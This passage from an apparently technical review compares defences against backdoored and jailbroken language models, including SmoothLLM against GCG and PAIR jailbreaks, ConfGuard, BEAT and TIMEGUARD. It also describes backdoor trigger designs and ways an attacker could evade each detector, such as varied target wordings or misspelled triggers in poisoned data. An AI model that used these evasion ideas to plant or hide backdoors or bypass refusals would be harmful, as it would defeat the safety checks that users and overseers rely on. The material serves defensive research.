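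| Trigger | Fires at q = 0.3 | Fires at q = 0.6 | q needed to stop it in most replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 70% | 40% | above 50% |
| Two words, both needed | 49% | 16% | above 29% |
| Three words, all needed | 34% | 6% | above 21% |
| One word written three times, any one enough | 97% | 78% | above 79% |

As with images, the model must also classify the damaged replicas correctly. With two labels, the true one needs more than half of all votes. For the three-word trigger at q = 0.3, the model must correctly classify at least 76% of the replicas in which the trigger fails. For the one-word trigger at q = 0.6, the required share is 83%, with three in five words missing.

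Deleting enough words to remove any one-word trigger from most replicas also removes any single word that decides an ordinary sentence's true label. If a review calls a film "not good", both words survive in 16% of replicas at a deletion rate of q = 0.6, while "good" survives alone in 24%, so more replicas read as praise than as criticism.

Some triggers need several words. *Lethe* describes an attack that spreads trigger words over different parts of the prompt and fires only when all are present, which makes accidental activation unlikely. A trigger phrase may need most of its words even if the attacker did not design it that way. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports that a backdoor with the trigger "tell me seriously" worked much less often when the prompt contained only "seriously". It contrasts this with image networks, where part of a trigger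 is often enough. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) found similar drops for "James Bond" when one word was missing or the order was reversed.

In the same study, however, "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" kept a noticeable part of the trigger's effect, so synonyms and misspellings may not disable it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can still activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. The table treats words as independent and all-or-nothing, so for some backdoors it shows the vote's best case.

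### SmoothLLM and jailbreak suffixes

The best-known language-model defence that votes over noisy copies of the input protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. One kind of jailbreak adds a long string of odd characters to the end of the request. An attack program called GCG finds this string by trial and error, using about 256,000 queries to the model.

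Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that these suffixes break easily. GCG's suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, two open models of that year. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut success to below 1% for two of the three kinds of change they tried. (The paper's text names insertions and changes to a block of neighbouring characters. A figure caption instead names replacements at scattered positions.) The defence applies this to the whole prompt, since it cannot know where a suffix begins:

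1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote on that yes-or-no question.
5. Return one of the answers that agree with the majority, chosen at random.

With scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. With two copies and 10% of characters changed, it still succeeded 14% of the time on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. A two-copy vote lets a jailbreak through only if both copies produce one, so single copies on Vicuna must have failed to stop the attack at least 14% of the time, well above the 1% for damaged suffixes. The judging may explain part of the difference, because Robey and colleagues noticed that judges can count a confused reply to a garbled prompt as a jailbreak.

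The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. On PIQA, a test of two-choice questions about everyday physical tasks, changing 5% of characters and voting over 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

### A short trigger is hard to hit

Robey and colleagues' mathematics assumes that a suffix stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. If α is the probability that one altered copy escapes the jailbreak, the vote succeeds with probability

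Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. As in the jury theorem, more copies help only if α is above one half.

α is high for GCG suffixes partly because the suffixes are long. The average prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, so changing 16 characters at random alters about nine in the suffix. In a prompt of the same length, the same noise would leave a five-letter backdoor trigger intact in 60% of copies, and a two-letter trigger such as "cf" in 82%. Even if a single wrong letter disabled the five-letter trigger, a vote would stop it only 37% of the time with 10 copies and 24% with 20.

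GCG searches for characters that happen to push a finished model past its refusals, though the model was never trained to respond to them. A backdoored model learned its trigger in training, from many different sentences, so the trigger may be less fragile. Cao and Gong's success against adversarial examples in images failed to carry over to backdoors for much the same reason. Robey and colleagues attacked a smoothed version of the model directly, but the resulting suffixes were no stronger. An attacker who controls training has the easier option of including misspelled triggers in the poisoned data.

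Results on PAIR, another jailbreak, support this caution. PAIR uses a second language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary English. The vote only halved its success on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it reduced it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. A trigger made of ordinary words could resist character changes at least as well as such a prompt.

### A vote on backdoored text classifiers

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests majority voting over noisy copies of a text directly against backdoors. In this setting, the attacker poisons a general-purpose language model before release, and a user downloads it and trains it further for a task such as classifying film reviews.

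The defence first looks for the trigger by altering different parts of the text and measuring how much the model's output changes. It then makes copies of the text with random insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, mostly in the parts that affect the output most. It runs the copies through 20 versions of the model, each with a little random noise in its last layers, and returns the most common label. The user must be able to train and alter the model, so the defence is more than a wrapper around it.

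On film reviews, three attacks against BERT, a small language model from 2018, succeeded 19% to 45% of the time despite the defence. Without noise in the weights, which makes the defence closer to an ordinary noise vote, they succeeded 28% to 51% of the time. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the attack that had been hardest to stop succeeded on 24% to 27% of triggered inputs across three tasks, and accuracy on clean inputs was 89% to 92%.

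He and colleagues compared their method with eight others, and it usually had the lowest attack success rate. These results are good by the field's standards but still far from the wrapper's 10% on small image triggers. The paper also reports a certified radius averaging 35% of the words or word pieces in a film review, which is hard to reconcile with triggers that work on up to 45% of reviews. Its theorem assumes that the smoothed model already agrees with a clean one on text without a trigger, and the average radius can be large even if many inputs have little protection.

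### When the answer is a paragraph

Most people now use language models to write text rather than to choose labels. A model asked ten times to summarise a letter may write ten good summaries that are all worded differently. Counting exact matches would then give each summary one vote, so none would have a majority.

SmoothLLM avoids this by voting on a single property of the answers, which works for jailbreaks because the defender knows what to look for. Someone worried about an unknown backdoor doesn't know whether it will insert a web link, add a security flaw to a program or slant an account of a politician. A judge that checks for harmful content would miss a faulty line of code.

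*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* instead votes on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and takes the most common next token across the noisy copies. This needs no judge and is the closest of these methods to adding Gaussian noise to pixels, but the defender needs access to the model's internals.

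Repeated generation is also slow. In one 2025 test, a model with 8 billion parameters took an average of 5.4 seconds to produce an answer of at most 50 tokens. At that rate, ten answers generated one after another would take 54 seconds, and a thousand, which a close vote can require, would take an hour and a half. Robey and colleagues argue that their defence is efficient because GCG needs many more queries than the vote does. But a backdoor attacker only has to do the work once, during training, while the defender has to generate extra answers for every prompt.

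### ConfGuard: a run of certain words

That timing comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *ConfGuard*), who wanted a detector that needs only the answer the model is already writing. They noticed that a backdoored model produces the attacker's sentence with unusual certainty. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target sentence and runs three rounds of training, the model trains on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary example three times, so it almost memorises the target.

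In normal writing, by contrast, several continuations are often possible, and the model's confidence drops at those points. ConfGuard therefore counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99, and resets the count to zero at any less certain token. If the count passes 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and raises an alarm. The user needs only the probability of each chosen token, which many commercial services provide, and doesn't need a second model or clean data.

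The table gives the share of attacks it detected and the share of clean inputs it wrongly flagged, averaged over five kinds of trigger. The target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program.

| Model | Social questions (SIQA) | Chat (UltraChat) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
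| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

ConfGuard increased the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds. It detected triggers based on sentence structure or on a biblical or Shakespearean style about as well as it detected rare-word triggers, because it doesn't examine the prompt. ONION, an older defence that deletes words which make a sentence less fluent, caught only 4% to 20% of the attacks on Llama.

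The method does less well at avoiding false alarms. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions, nearly one clean answer in five triggered an alarm. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on these questions or similar ones, so it was confident even though no backdoor had been triggered. A model that correctly recites a famous poem or a standard software licence could also cause false alarms.

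The method also depends on a fixed target. Wang and colleagues tested two other targets, a recommended web address and a request for a malicious website, and got similar results, but each was a single repeated sentence. An attacker could train the model on many wordings of the same message, which would bring back the uncertain tokens that reset the count. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests gives the model no fixed sentence to memorise, because each request needs a different answer.

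### Probing with a request the model should refuse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe Before You Talk*, designed a detector called BEAT for that kind of backdoor. The model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use, and so passes a safety check, but complies when the trigger is present. The refusals that disappear are much alike, even though the answers that replace them vary.

BEAT keeps one harmful request as a probe. To check a user's prompt, it puts the prompt after the probe and sends both to the model. A normal prompt leaves the refusal in place, even if the prompt is itself harmful. A trigger in the prompt switches off the model's refusals, including its refusal of the probe. The detector works as follows:

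1. From 10 harmful requests, choose as the probe the one to which the model replies most consistently.
2. Collect 10 replies to the probe alone and keep the first 10 words of each. These can be stored and reused.
3. Collect 10 replies to the probe followed by the user's prompt, again keeping 10 words.
4. Convert all the replies to vectors that represent their meaning, and measure how far apart the two sets are.
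5. Refuse the prompt if the distance is above a threshold.

Ten-word samples are enough because a model that refuses usually does so at once. In the tests, longer samples made detection worse because they added varying reasons for the refusal. Each check therefore generates only about 100 words, and the user doesn't need token probabilities or access to the weights.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with a word, a phrase or a longer text as the trigger. They also tested it on five other backdoored models based on Llama 2. BEAT's area under the ROC curve averaged 99.6%, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the area fell to 93.7%, and using three probes raised it to 96.5%.

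The paper also tested two detectors that disturb the user's prompt, as STRIP does with images. One deletes each word in turn and looks for a large change in the answer. The other translates the prompt into German and back. The average area under the ROC curve ranged from 76% to 89% for deletion and from 81% to 96% for translation. Against the sentence-structure trigger, deletion scored 44.6%, slightly worse than chance.

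The deletion results are relevant to the word-dropping calculation. On Llama and Mistral, the detector did worse on phrase triggers than on one-word triggers. With one set of harmful prompts on Llama, the area was 92% for the one-word trigger and 76% for the phrase. If a backdoor needed every word of a phrase, removing any one of them would switch it off, and the detector should do at least as well on phrases as on single words. Part of the phrase was therefore probably still enough to activate the backdoor in many cases. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, so this may depend on the model.

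BEAT works only on triggers that weaken refusals. A trigger that makes the model recommend a particular website would not change the model's reply to the probe. An attacker might also train a trigger to work only at the start of a prompt, where BEAT always puts the probe. Like ConfGuard, BEAT gives the user a warning instead of an answer.

### Forecasts have no label to keep

Time-series models take recent readings from many sensors, called channels, and predict the next ones. The backdoor makes the forecast for some channels follow a pattern that the attacker chose. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (May 2026) adapted 13 existing defences for such models, including three that test an input's stability when the model is in use. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, first for a fixed trigger and then for one that differs for each input.

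| Detector | Road traffic | Weather | Power transformers | Time for 200 traffic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.518 / 0.501 | 0.300 / 0.497 | 0.490 / 0.477 | 278 s |
| TeCo | 0.563 / 0.478 | 0.581 / 0.547 | 0.614 / 0.524 | 38 s |
| IBD-PSC | 0.364 / 0.486 | 0.317 / 0.390 | 0.378 / 0.486 | 10 s |

The 200 forecasts took 2.5 seconds without a detector. STRIP multiplied the computing time by more than 100 and did no better than chance on road traffic.

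Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the generally poor results. First, the attacker changed only 30% of the channels, so a score for the whole input mostly reflects channels without a trigger, whereas a sticky note in a picture can decide the only label the picture gets. Second, a forecast is a set of continuous numbers that shift a little whenever the input does, with or without a trigger, while an image classifier can return "speed limit" for every blend.

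STRIP's score of 0.300 suggests that the fixed trigger on weather data made forecasts less stable than usual, and IBD-PSC scored below 0.5 in all six tests. Treating unusually stable inputs as triggered worked well for patches on photographs, but here it would tend to rate clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones.

The idea behind voting may still work for forecasts. None of the 13 defences combined forecasts from noisy copies, but a defender could take their median for each channel. Suppose the honest forecast is 100 cars, the attacker's is 200, and the trigger survives in 30% of the copies. The average would be 130, while the median would stay at about 100. Working channel by channel also seems sensible, because Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, which selects reliable training data for each channel separately, stopped working when they applied it to whole inputs. We can't tell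 from the stability scores alone whether noise would break these triggers before it spoiled the forecast, which is also the question for images.
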